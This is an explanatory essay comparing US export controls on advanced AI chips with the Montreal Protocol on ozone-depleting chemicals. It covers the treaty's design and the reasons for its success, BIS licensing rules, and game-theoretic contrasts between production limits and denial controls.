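# Advanced AI chip export controls compared with the Montreal Protocol

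## What did the ozone treaty do, and what do chip export controls do?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits, and for most purposes ends, the production of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The AI chip export controls are US regulations that began in October 2022 and that some allies have partly matched. They require sellers to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI chips, or the machines that make such chips, to China and some other countries.

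The case for comparing the two is that both act on a physical good close to its source. The treaty dealt with the factories instead of policing the hundreds of millions of people who owned a refrigerator or spray can containing ozone-destroying gas. AI software is easy to copy, but it needs chips to run on, and those are made in a small number of very expensive plants.

### The chemicals and the ozone layer

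Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, they are barely toxic and they hardly react with anything, so industry used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, to propel aerosol sprays, to blow plastic foam and to clean electronic parts. Their stability is also the trouble with them. Very little in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. In the simplest case two reactions follow:

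Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine, which reaches the stratosphere partly from fire-extinguishing gases called halons, does similar damage.

Ozone losses are worst over Antarctica, and *Time-varying trends from Arctic ozonesonde time series in the years 1994–2022* explains why. Most freed chlorine soon ends up in two fairly harmless gases, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the polar winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex isolates the air inside it, which grows cold enough for clouds to form. The two gases react on the surfaces of those clouds and release the chlorine, which begins destroying ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Scientists first reported this seasonal thinning, known as the "ozone hole", in 1985.

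### What the treaty requires

The Montreal Protocol began with a modest target, to halve CFC use from 1986 levels by the end of the century. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it at the outset. Later amendments and adjustments replaced this cut with a phase-out and extended the controls to nearly 100 chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol's central rules limit each country's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, imports 10 and exports 60 therefore has a production of 100 tonnes and a consumption of 50, and a separate limit applies to each. Both limits are needed because most countries never made CFCs, so a production limit alone would not affect them, but a consumption limit caps their imports. The treaty excludes from production any amount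 that a firm destroys or uses up entirely as feedstock (raw material for another chemical).

Governments report their production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals every year to a UN secretariat in Nairobi. The treaty also bars members from trading them with countries that have not joined. That rule had a strong effect in 1987 but has almost none now, because every country has joined.

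Developing countries got different terms. An Article 5 country, after the article that defines the group, is a developing country whose consumption per person was low when the controls came in. It has later deadlines, originally ten years later, and can draw on the Multilateral Fund, into which richer members pay. An Executive Committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather and climate.)

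### What it achieved

Production of ozone-depleting substances has almost stopped. At the November 2026 meeting of the treaty's members in Kigali, Meg Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, said that 99.5 per cent of these substances had been phased out. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

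Full recovery is therefore expected around the middle of the century. Recovery usually means a return to the ozone levels of 1980, before the hole appeared. With current policies in place, WMO (2025) expects this by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA CSL's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the web page of a US government laboratory that helps to prepare it. Any new dates in the full report will replace those given here.

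The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the treaty is working, because the weather also affects it. In 2025 the hole was among the smallest in decades, and ozone loss peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). A year later the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles over the season. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. His comparison holds the weather fixed, so it is better evidence of the treaty's effect than the hole's ranking.

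The treaty's one real gap is its exemption for feedstocks. Negotiators left them out because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that this assumption no longer holds. According to Down To Earth's report on the results, *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. At current rates, this would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by around seven years, to about 2073. WMO gives 2040 for the same regions, so the two calculations evidently measure recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more useful than the date. A delay of around seven years weakens the treaty's record but hardly overturns it.

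### How an AI chip comes to exist

A CFC plant mixes a few cheap ingredients. An AI chip passes through several industries, usually in several countries, before it does any work.

An advanced AI chip begins as a set of design files. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia, the American company best known for AI chips, use specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors. Most design firms own no factory, so they send the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

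The foundry prints the design onto silicon discs. In lithography, a machine projects light in the pattern of one layer of the circuit onto a disc coated with a light-sensitive film. Other machines then etch away or deposit material following that pattern. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers over several months. The finest layers need the shortest wavelengths. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres or more. A foundry with only DUV machines can still print quite fine features by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

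High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other factories. It consists of stacked memory chips connected vertically, and it can feed data to a processor far faster than ordinary memory can. In packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. The result is what a customer would recognise as an AI chip. Server makers put a handful of these chips into each machine, and data-centre operators link thousands of machines by fast networks and supply the power and cooling.

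A rough calculation shows why AI training needs so many chips. An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it handles text in fragments called tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at a respectable 40 per cent of that peak, would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of these chips would need about 17 days if the work divides cleanly.

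Running the finished model takes far less arithmetic, about two operations per parameter for each token, but the work recurs with every request. Memory speed is often the limit, because the chip must read through the parameters again to produce each new token. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each, a chip whose memory delivers 4 trillion bytes a second can do this 40 times a second. Operators serve many users on each pass, so that one read produces tokens for all of them. Even so, a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data, which helps explain why the US control list covers HBM separately.

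These are rules of thumb. Many current models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and better methods keep lowering the computing power needed for a given level of ability. But at any moment, a developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users than an equally skilled developer with fewer.

### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its starting point is a list. Each kind of controlled good has a classification number with a technical description: 3A090 covers high-performance chips and, since December 2024, HBM, while 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. Chip-making machines have numbers of their own. (In its newer rules the US government writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.)

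A listed good can still be exported, but the sale may need a licence, depending on the destination, the user and the use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes examples of each in the rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026. Advanced chips need a licence for export to several groups of countries, among them Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on. In those five countries, it exempts users that are qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. A licence is also needed anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the chips will be used in a data centre that provides significant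 computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations, and a sale to one of them can require a licence even where the same sale to another organisation in that country would not.

The licence obligation also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so a buyer in a permitted place who resells the chips may need a licence too.

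BIS judges each export application by a review policy set out in the regulations. The policy can be a presumption of approval, which makes a licence close to a formality, a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban, or case-by-case review, which gives officials the most discretion. Two countries can therefore face the same licence requirement but have very different access to chips. BIS can loosen or tighten a control considerably by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

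The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Without it, the controls would matter little, because the foundries that make the best chips are mostly in Asia. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a European designer, who sells it to a buyer in China. No American company is a party to the sale, and the chip never enters the United States. The sale still needs a US licence, because the chip is of a listed kind and the foundry's production line includes American machines, as practically every advanced line does. A company that goes ahead without a licence risks penalties and the loss of its own American supplies.

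The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each version of the rule applies to specific combinations of goods, destinations, users and uses. The version for advanced chips covers goods bound for anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that scope. US rules therefore apply to covered chips wherever they go, but they don't require a licence for every sale.

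### What the controls are for

In October 2022 the US government said its controls aimed to limit China's ability to do things that would significantly threaten American national security and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated the reasoning in 2024, saying that advanced chips could help China modernise its military, improve the calculations used to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and violate human rights through mass surveillance. The US also controlled chipmaking machines because China would no longer need to buy advanced chips if it could make them at home. In explaining the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the agency added that advanced AI could support cyberattacks and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

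The official justification for the controls is military use and human rights. Morrison Foerster, whose lawyers advise companies on complying with the rules, read the purpose more broadly, as an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power to build and run frontier AI models for civilian as well as military ends. The design of the controls fits that reading fairly well, since a licence requirement for a whole country covers both commercial laboratories and military buyers. But the agency also cites China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between the civilian and military sectors, and that gives the US government a reason not to rely on a buyer's word about what the chips are for. The agency does not claim reducing the world's production of advanced chips as a goal. It describes the controls as calibrated to hit China's advanced production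 "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains".

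## Why did the Montreal Protocol succeed?

Scholars broadly agree that the Montreal Protocol worked, but they disagree about why. Some credit the people who negotiated and ran it, and others credit its design. Still others argue that CFCs were unusually easy to give up, which would make the treaty a less useful model for other technologies.

### Diplomacy and expert advice

Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, gave most of the credit to diplomacy and American leadership in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Plenty of evidence supports him. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978 and began asking other countries to do the same in 1983. In the final negotiations, the Americans wanted a 95 per cent cut and the European Community, home to several large producers, wanted a freeze. They settled on 50 per cent. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme,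 also mattered a great deal. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) describes how Tolba talked privately with difficult delegates and then made proposals based on what they had said.

The timing was lucky too. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. When British scientists reported the ozone hole two months later, negotiators already had a framework for responding.

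American leadership needs explaining, though. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that in 1982, members of the US delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The United States later refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. Good diplomacy alone can't explain both the country's leadership on ozone and its refusal to ratify Kyoto.

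Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on expert assessment of technology. After 1987 the treaty's members set up panels to advise them on the science and on how quickly each industry could stop using the chemicals. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, call the method "start and strengthen", in which governments agree on a modest cut, ask the experts what has become possible, and then cut further. Andersen helped run the technology panel, so this is partly an insider's account. The panel had committees for aerosols, foams, refrigeration, solvents, halons and methyl bromide, and recruited experts from industry as well as governments and universities.

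Those experts also applied what they learned in their jobs. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) gives the example of oil and gas company representatives who served on panels about halons, then changed how their companies, and eventually the whole industry, fought fires.

Parson's explanation fits the years after 1987 well. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), developed countries moved from a promise to halve CFCs by 1998 to a nearly complete phase-out by the end of 1995. But the panels can't explain why governments signed the protocol, because the panels didn't exist yet.

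### American self-interest

Sunstein argues that the treaty succeeded because it was a very good deal for the United States and American officials knew it. He relies on estimates the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time. The sums below are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only American costs and benefits.

| | No controls | US acts alone | Countries join the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
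| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent, so the cuts were worthwhile even without a promise from any other country. Other countries' participation was worth a further $2,202 billion to Americans, at no extra cost to the United States.

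The estimates leave out the case in which everyone else cuts and the United States does not. Free riding in this way would have been better for the United States only if its own cuts contributed less than $21 billion of the $3,575 billion, or about 0.6 per cent. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, so such a small share is hard to believe. On these figures, the United States should have cut its use whatever others did, so the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the effort to others and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

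These numbers depend on bold assumptions. The EPA projected that without controls, more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165 and there would be more than 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce those figures to 200,000 and two million. Analysts then put a money value on the difference and applied a fairly low discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future costs and benefits. The choice of rate matters a lot over such a long period. A benefit of $100 a century from now counts as about $14 today at 2 per cent, but less than $1 at 5 per cent.

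Sunstein also gives a rough global estimate, which builds on a Canadian study and stops at 2060. It puts the benefits at $1,131 billion, nearly five times the costs of $235 billion. These global benefits are less than a third of those the EPA estimated for the United States alone. The gap suggests that much of the EPA's total comes from preventing deaths in the distant future, although the methods differ in other ways too.

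Daniel Magraw, whose reply accompanied a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that Sunstein played down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change. The first objection casts some doubt on the exact figures, but less on the conclusion about ozone, since the EPA would have had to overstate the benefits by a factor of 65 for acting alone not to be worth the cost. Sunstein also needs only to show that officials believed the treaty was worth it. The Reagan administration was divided, with the budget office sceptical of strict controls, and Benedick described a favourable study by the president's economic advisers as "a major break" in that dispute.

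The United States still wanted a treaty, mainly because American cuts alone would have delayed the damage without preventing it, as production elsewhere kept growing (last row of the table). Sunstein adds that some governments would make large cuts only if others did, and that American chemical companies were keener to develop substitutes if they could sell them worldwide.

### Getting other countries to join

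This kind of self-interest explains the American position better than India's or China's. In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett emphasises the treaty's ban on trade with non-members, which made staying out more costly with each country that joined, so the agreement largely enforced itself.

DeSombre thinks trade measures were not enough. They put pressure on a country that has to import CFCs, but China and India could make their own and might have formed a separate trading bloc with other countries outside the treaty. Among the major CFC users in the developing world, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined by the time of the negotiations for the 1990 London amendments, which created the Multilateral Fund. China joined soon after the amendments, and India and Brazil followed in 1992.

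Rich countries could afford the fund because they expected to gain so much. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on an environmental law blog, makes this point and adds that the same isn't true of climate policy, because the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and can't pay the wealthy emitters to stop. So the rival explanations are less opposed than they look. American interest explains who pushed hardest for a treaty, and the trade measures and the fund explain how it came to include nearly every country.

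### What existed in 1987 and what came later

DeSombre argues that industry did not yet have replacements for CFCs when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, although many people assume they signed because replacements were available. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for new substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. That year an American industry group said it expected no fully satisfactory alternatives in the foreseeable future. European officials suspected that US companies had secretly developed some, but DeSombre finds no evidence that they had.

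Substitutes then arrived quickly. In 1988 AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics, food packaging and some other uses. Others cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, and companies would hardly have developed them without a law that guaranteed customers. Sunstein gives a slightly different account, in which progress on substitutes in 1986 helped change the industry's position. The two accounts are compatible if substitutes were technically likely in 1987 but not yet for sale. In October 1986 DuPont said that, with the right incentives, it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years.

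Other conditions helped from the start. Every country shares the ozone layer, although the risk of skin cancer is greater for light-skinned people. There were few producers, about 15 by one count the Stimson Center cites. The chemicals were also easy to measure. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on international rules for cooling the climate with particles in the stratosphere, attributes much of the treaty's success to this. Countries are responsible for the amounts they produce and consume, which they can measure directly, rather than for the thickness of the ozone layer, which is open to dispute.

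The negotiators used ozone depletion potential (ODP) to combine several chemicals into one total. A chemical's ODP is the ozone loss that a kilogram of it causes compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, a common CFC. A country multiplies the amount of each chemical by its ODP and adds up the results. The limits apply to the total for each group of similar chemicals, so a country could first give up whichever ones were easiest to replace.

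The 1987 agreement included the trade restrictions, the reporting system and the later deadlines for developing countries. The expert panels and the fund came afterwards. Negotiators working on other problems can copy these measures, most of which are institutions, but they can't reproduce the Protocol's initial advantages, which were mostly facts about the atmosphere or the chemical industry.

### Methyl bromide

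Institutions were not always enough, even for ozone. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers use to fumigate soil and crops, also destroys ozone. In 1997 developed countries agreed to end its use in 2005, after cutting it by a quarter by 1999, by half two years later and by 70 per cent in 2003. Developing countries had until 2015.

The members also agreed to exempt "critical uses" of methyl bromide, which turned out to be a large loophole. They had accepted only a very small number of essential uses for CFCs, mainly in medicine and laboratories. But a government could seek an exemption for methyl bromide by arguing that going without it would cause significant market disruption, a much easier test to meet. American strawberry growers were among those who benefited. Canan and colleagues, drawing on work by co-author Gareau, write that farming interests backed by the United States, Canada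 and Australia threatened the treaty's scientific basis, integrity and momentum. Countries eventually phased out most uses, but well behind schedule.

By then the treaty had its expert panels, its fund and its trade restrictions. The important difference was who would bear the cost. Farmers feared losing money, and the country that had led the effort in 1987 was now among those asking for delay. This roughly fits Sunstein's explanation and is hard to explain by leadership or good design alone. The design did help keep the delay from becoming permanent, because governments had to keep applying for exemptions and justifying them to the other members.

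### Earlier comparisons with AI

DeSombre called the treaty "remarkably particular" and warned against drawing lessons from it too freely. The treaty covered a limited set of mostly man-made chemicals with specific industrial uses. The industrialised countries had caused most of the problem and were the most worried about it, so they were willing to regulate their own companies. In 2000, DeSombre also feared that large developing countries would refuse to phase out the chemicals or would demand ever more money for doing so. That fear has proved too pessimistic, but the warning about applying the treaty's lessons to other problems still holds.

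Several writers have nevertheless used the treaty as a guide to AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to oversee advanced AI, cites the CFC phase-out as a precedent. The phase-out shows that countries can agree to stop making something dangerous, but not that AI meets the conditions that made agreement possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a more careful comparison. It lists three of these conditions: scientific consensus about the risk, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements for those who stand to lose. It also cautions that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors, and has more immediate consequences for competition.

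In 2024 Tom Dlal posted a tribute to the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. One commenter replied that ozone was a misleading model for AI because it had been an exceptionally easy problem, with few plants and simple substitution. The response was that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of leading laboratories in one country, so pausing them for a while would not be so hard. But substitution looked simple only afterwards, and leading AI developers are no longer so clearly confined to one country. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones.

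Finke adapts the two stages of the ozone negotiations, in which the Vienna Convention came two years before any binding limits. Finke argues that AI develops too fast for this order, since ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear while AI progress is exponential. Finke therefore proposes setting limits first, starting with a cap on the computing power used to train a model. A new organisation would then have five years to propose the conditions for relaxing the cap.

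Finke and the MAGIC proposal both have in mind agreements that would bind the countries making them. The US chip controls are not an agreement of that kind, but the explanations of the ozone treaty's success still suggest seven conditions to look for:

1. Shared harm and gain: the countries that accept limits also suffer from the problem, and they expect the limits to bring them more than they cost.
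2. Few producers: a small number of companies make the good, so governments can control it at the source.
3. A common measure: everyone counts the good in the same unit, and that unit tracks the harm reasonably well.
4. Substitutes: users have a harmless replacement at a tolerable price, or can expect one soon.
5. Verification: governments can detect enough cheating to keep it small. It need not be perfect, since the ozone treaty survived a sizeable black market in CFCs.
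6. Inducements to join: a country that might stay out gains something by taking part or loses something by refusing.
7. Limits that tighten and last: governments can strengthen the limits as knowledge improves, and the limits survive changes of government and pressure from industry.

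## Do chip controls restrain everyone or only deny rivals?

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the United States agreed to halve its own production and use of CFCs. The chip controls don't limit how many advanced chips American companies can buy or how many TSMC can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decides only which foreign buyers may have the chips.

The Montreal Protocol relied on production limits, which cap how much of a good each member may make. The chip controls are denial controls, which stop chosen buyers from getting a good that others may make and use freely. Both stop shipments at a border, but they affect the total amount of the good differently and give the countries that lose supply different reasons to cooperate.

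### Why the treaty capped both production and consumption

The Montreal Protocol limits both a country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. During the 1987 negotiations, the European Community at first wanted to cap production alone, while the United States and most other countries wanted to cap consumption. Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated this part of the treaty for the United States, described the dispute in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. European companies exported about 40 per cent of their output. Under a cap on production alone, they could have kept supplying customers at home by exporting less, and the countries that bought from them would have taken most of the cut. Reinstein thought this would give Europe "a lock on the global market".

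Suppose one region makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, uses 60 and exports 40 to a country that makes none. The table compares what can happen under different rules if the region puts itself first.

| Rule | Made by producer | Used by producer | Used by importer | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Production halved | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Production and consumption both halved | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
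| Exports to the importer denied | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Halving production alone protects the ozone layer just as well as halving both production and consumption, but the producing region gives up only a sixth of its use while the importer loses everything. With both limits, each side gives up half. Under the denial control in the last row, the importer again gets nothing, but the total does not fall if the producing region can use the extra 40 tonnes. That might be hard with a refrigerant, but it is much easier with AI chips, which many buyers want.

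Over dinner, Reinstein and a European counterpart worked out the compromise of capping both. Each negotiator had instructions to hold firm, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it. The Europeans accepted fairly easily, but the US Environmental Protection Agency objected, and Reinstein had to overrule it in the week of the final talks. The compromise also let companies close some plants and transfer their quotas to others, even across borders, because a chemical plant running below about 70 per cent of capacity is uneconomic.

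Neither side's motives were purely environmental. Reinstein recalled that Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, suspected European officials of protecting ICI, a British chemical company that did not yet have substitutes for CFCs. Reinstein thought the talks had become a kind of trade negotiation between companies that were ready for the new market and those that were not. The negotiators still had to find limits that competing producers would all accept for themselves.

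According to the OECD, the Montreal Protocol also let developed countries produce up to 15 per cent above their limits to meet developing countries' basic needs, partly so that those countries would not build new CFC plants. The protocol calculates a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Chip controls restrict only imports, and only for chosen countries. If governments limited both production and consumption of AI chips, the production limit would mainly affect Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best ones, and the consumption limit would most affect the United States, which uses the most.

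### A trade ban that ended when a country joined

One part of the Montreal Protocol does look like an export control. *Article 4* of the 1987 text, published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making these chemicals to non-members, much as the United States now restricts sales of chipmaking machines.

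The Protocol's original text banned only developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members. Richer members could still do so, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. For example, the producing region in the table's third row makes 50 tonnes, uses 30 and exports 20. If 5 of the exported tonnes go to a non-member, the region may subtract only 15, so its official consumption rises to 35, which is over its limit. It must then drop the customer, cut its own use or persuade the customer to join. Later amendments replaced this rule with a ban on all members' exports to non-members.

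The treaty also threatened trade in finished goods. Members agreed to ban imports from non-members of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also promised to study a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, especially electronics, which manufacturers cleaned with CFCs. This threatened South Korea, which exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989. A ban on the chemicals alone might not have persuaded it to join. By 1990 its own factories made about half of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used, up from about a third a year earlier, and they could probably have grown to meet all its needs. Korea joined in 1992. A year later the treaty's experts concluded that a ban on products made with CFCs was not worth pursuing, because the chemicals left little or no trace. The threat had apparently worked even though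 members could hardly have carried it out. But Korea also stood to gain from the fund, the later deadlines and a healthier ozone layer.

A country could escape all of this by joining the treaty. Article 4 also let members exempt any non-member that met the treaty's limits and reported its data. Reinstein recalled that the negotiators added this clause to satisfy world trade rules, which forbid discrimination between countries in the same situation, and that it applied only to Colombia. Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough.

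China has no equivalent way out of the chip controls. It faces a licence requirement because it is on the D:5 arms-embargo list, and limiting its own AI development would not remove it from that list. A Chinese laboratory with strict safety rules would need the same licence as one with none. The controls also contain no limits on US AI development that China could match.

### Two games

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models a prisoner's dilemma in which five identical countries each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits all of them, such as a healthy ozone layer. Each contribution gives every country 2 points, including the one that makes it. A country that keeps its contribution gets 5 points instead, so it always earns 3 points more than by contributing, whatever the others do. Yet each country ends up with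 only 5 points if nobody contributes, compared with 10 if everybody does.

Now suppose that the contributors form an agreement, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone outside, and that the outsiders retaliate. Free trade with a partner is worth 3 points and a trade war with it is worth nothing. The payoffs for one country then depend on how many of the other four have joined:

| Others who have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
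|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

For example, if three other countries have joined, a country that also joins gets 17 points, with 8 from the four contributions and 9 from free trade with its three partners. If it stays out, it gets 14 points, with 5 for keeping its own contribution, 6 from the others' contributions and 3 from trade with the one other outsider.

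A country does better by joining if at least three others have joined, and by staying out if two or fewer have. When all five are in, none can gain by leaving alone, because it would drop from 22 points to 13. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. But all five staying out is also an equilibrium, because the first country to join would fall from 17 points to 2.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the game on groups of five students in Germany. When a single player could impose the link between trade and contributions on the whole group, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 of those coordinated well. They then cut the value of free trade from 3 points to 1, so joining was worthwhile only if all four others joined. Every group tried the link, but fewer than half succeeded. Groups did better when the link took effect only after enough players had committed to it. With the lower trade value, three-quarters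 of the groups tried this version and coordinated successfully. The ozone treaty had a similar safeguard, since it entered into force only after a minimum number of countries had ratified it.

The model treats countries as identical, which they are not. The United States had good reason to cut CFCs even on its own, so the game fits a country like Korea better. The model also covers only governments' decisions to join, and leaves out smugglers, who had their own reasons to ignore those decisions. But it explains how a trade penalty could help build an agreement. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) makes the more general point that protecting a shared resource can remain a prisoner's dilemma while sanctions make joining the treaty attractive to each country, provided that enough others join.

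A denial control creates a different game. Suppose the United States and China care only about their relative position in AI, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If the United States sells chips freely, China gains 10 points and the United States loses 10. If it refuses to sell and China accepts this, both get zero. If it refuses and China evades the control by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making its own, China gains 4 points after costs and the United States loses 4.

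In this game, the United States does better by refusing, whatever China does. China's best reply is to evade, since 4 is better than zero. If allies join the controls and cut the gain from evasion from 4 points to 1, China still does better by evading. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, each new member makes joining more attractive to those still outside. Here China has nothing to join, so the controls work only as well as they are enforced. Evasion stops being China's best reply only when its net payoff is below zero.

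In the real contest, American companies also earn money from selling chips. If sales to China were worth 7 points to the United States, selling would leave it at −3, better than the −4 it gets from a leaky ban. The more China can recover by evasion, the less revenue it takes to make selling attractive. The second Trump administration has moved in roughly this direction. It relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

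The two countries may also share some dangers. If a serious AI accident would hurt both, each could prefer a joint limit to unrestricted competition. A joint limit isn't possible in a game where one country can only sell or refuse and the other can only accept or evade.

### World computing power is still growing

The chip controls have not capped total AI computing power, which is still growing very fast. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023.

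Analysts often measure the computing power of different AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia processor from 2022. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, or roughly an eighth of the January total.

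The controls are one of the things that affect where computing power ends up. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), a study of data centres' energy use, identifies 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024, measured by electrical power, of which the United States had 67 per cent. Under plans that operators have disclosed, the total could reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73 per cent in the United States and about 5 per cent in China. The Chinese figure is probably too low, since Chinese operators may disclose less, and the American lead has other causes, such as the wealth of the largest American technology companies.

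These figures can't show that every chip refused to China goes to another buyer. Chipmakers might have built more factories if they could have sold freely to Chinese customers, so the controls may have reduced the total supply of chips a little. But while factories sell nearly everything they make, blocking a sale to China mostly moves the chip to another buyer.

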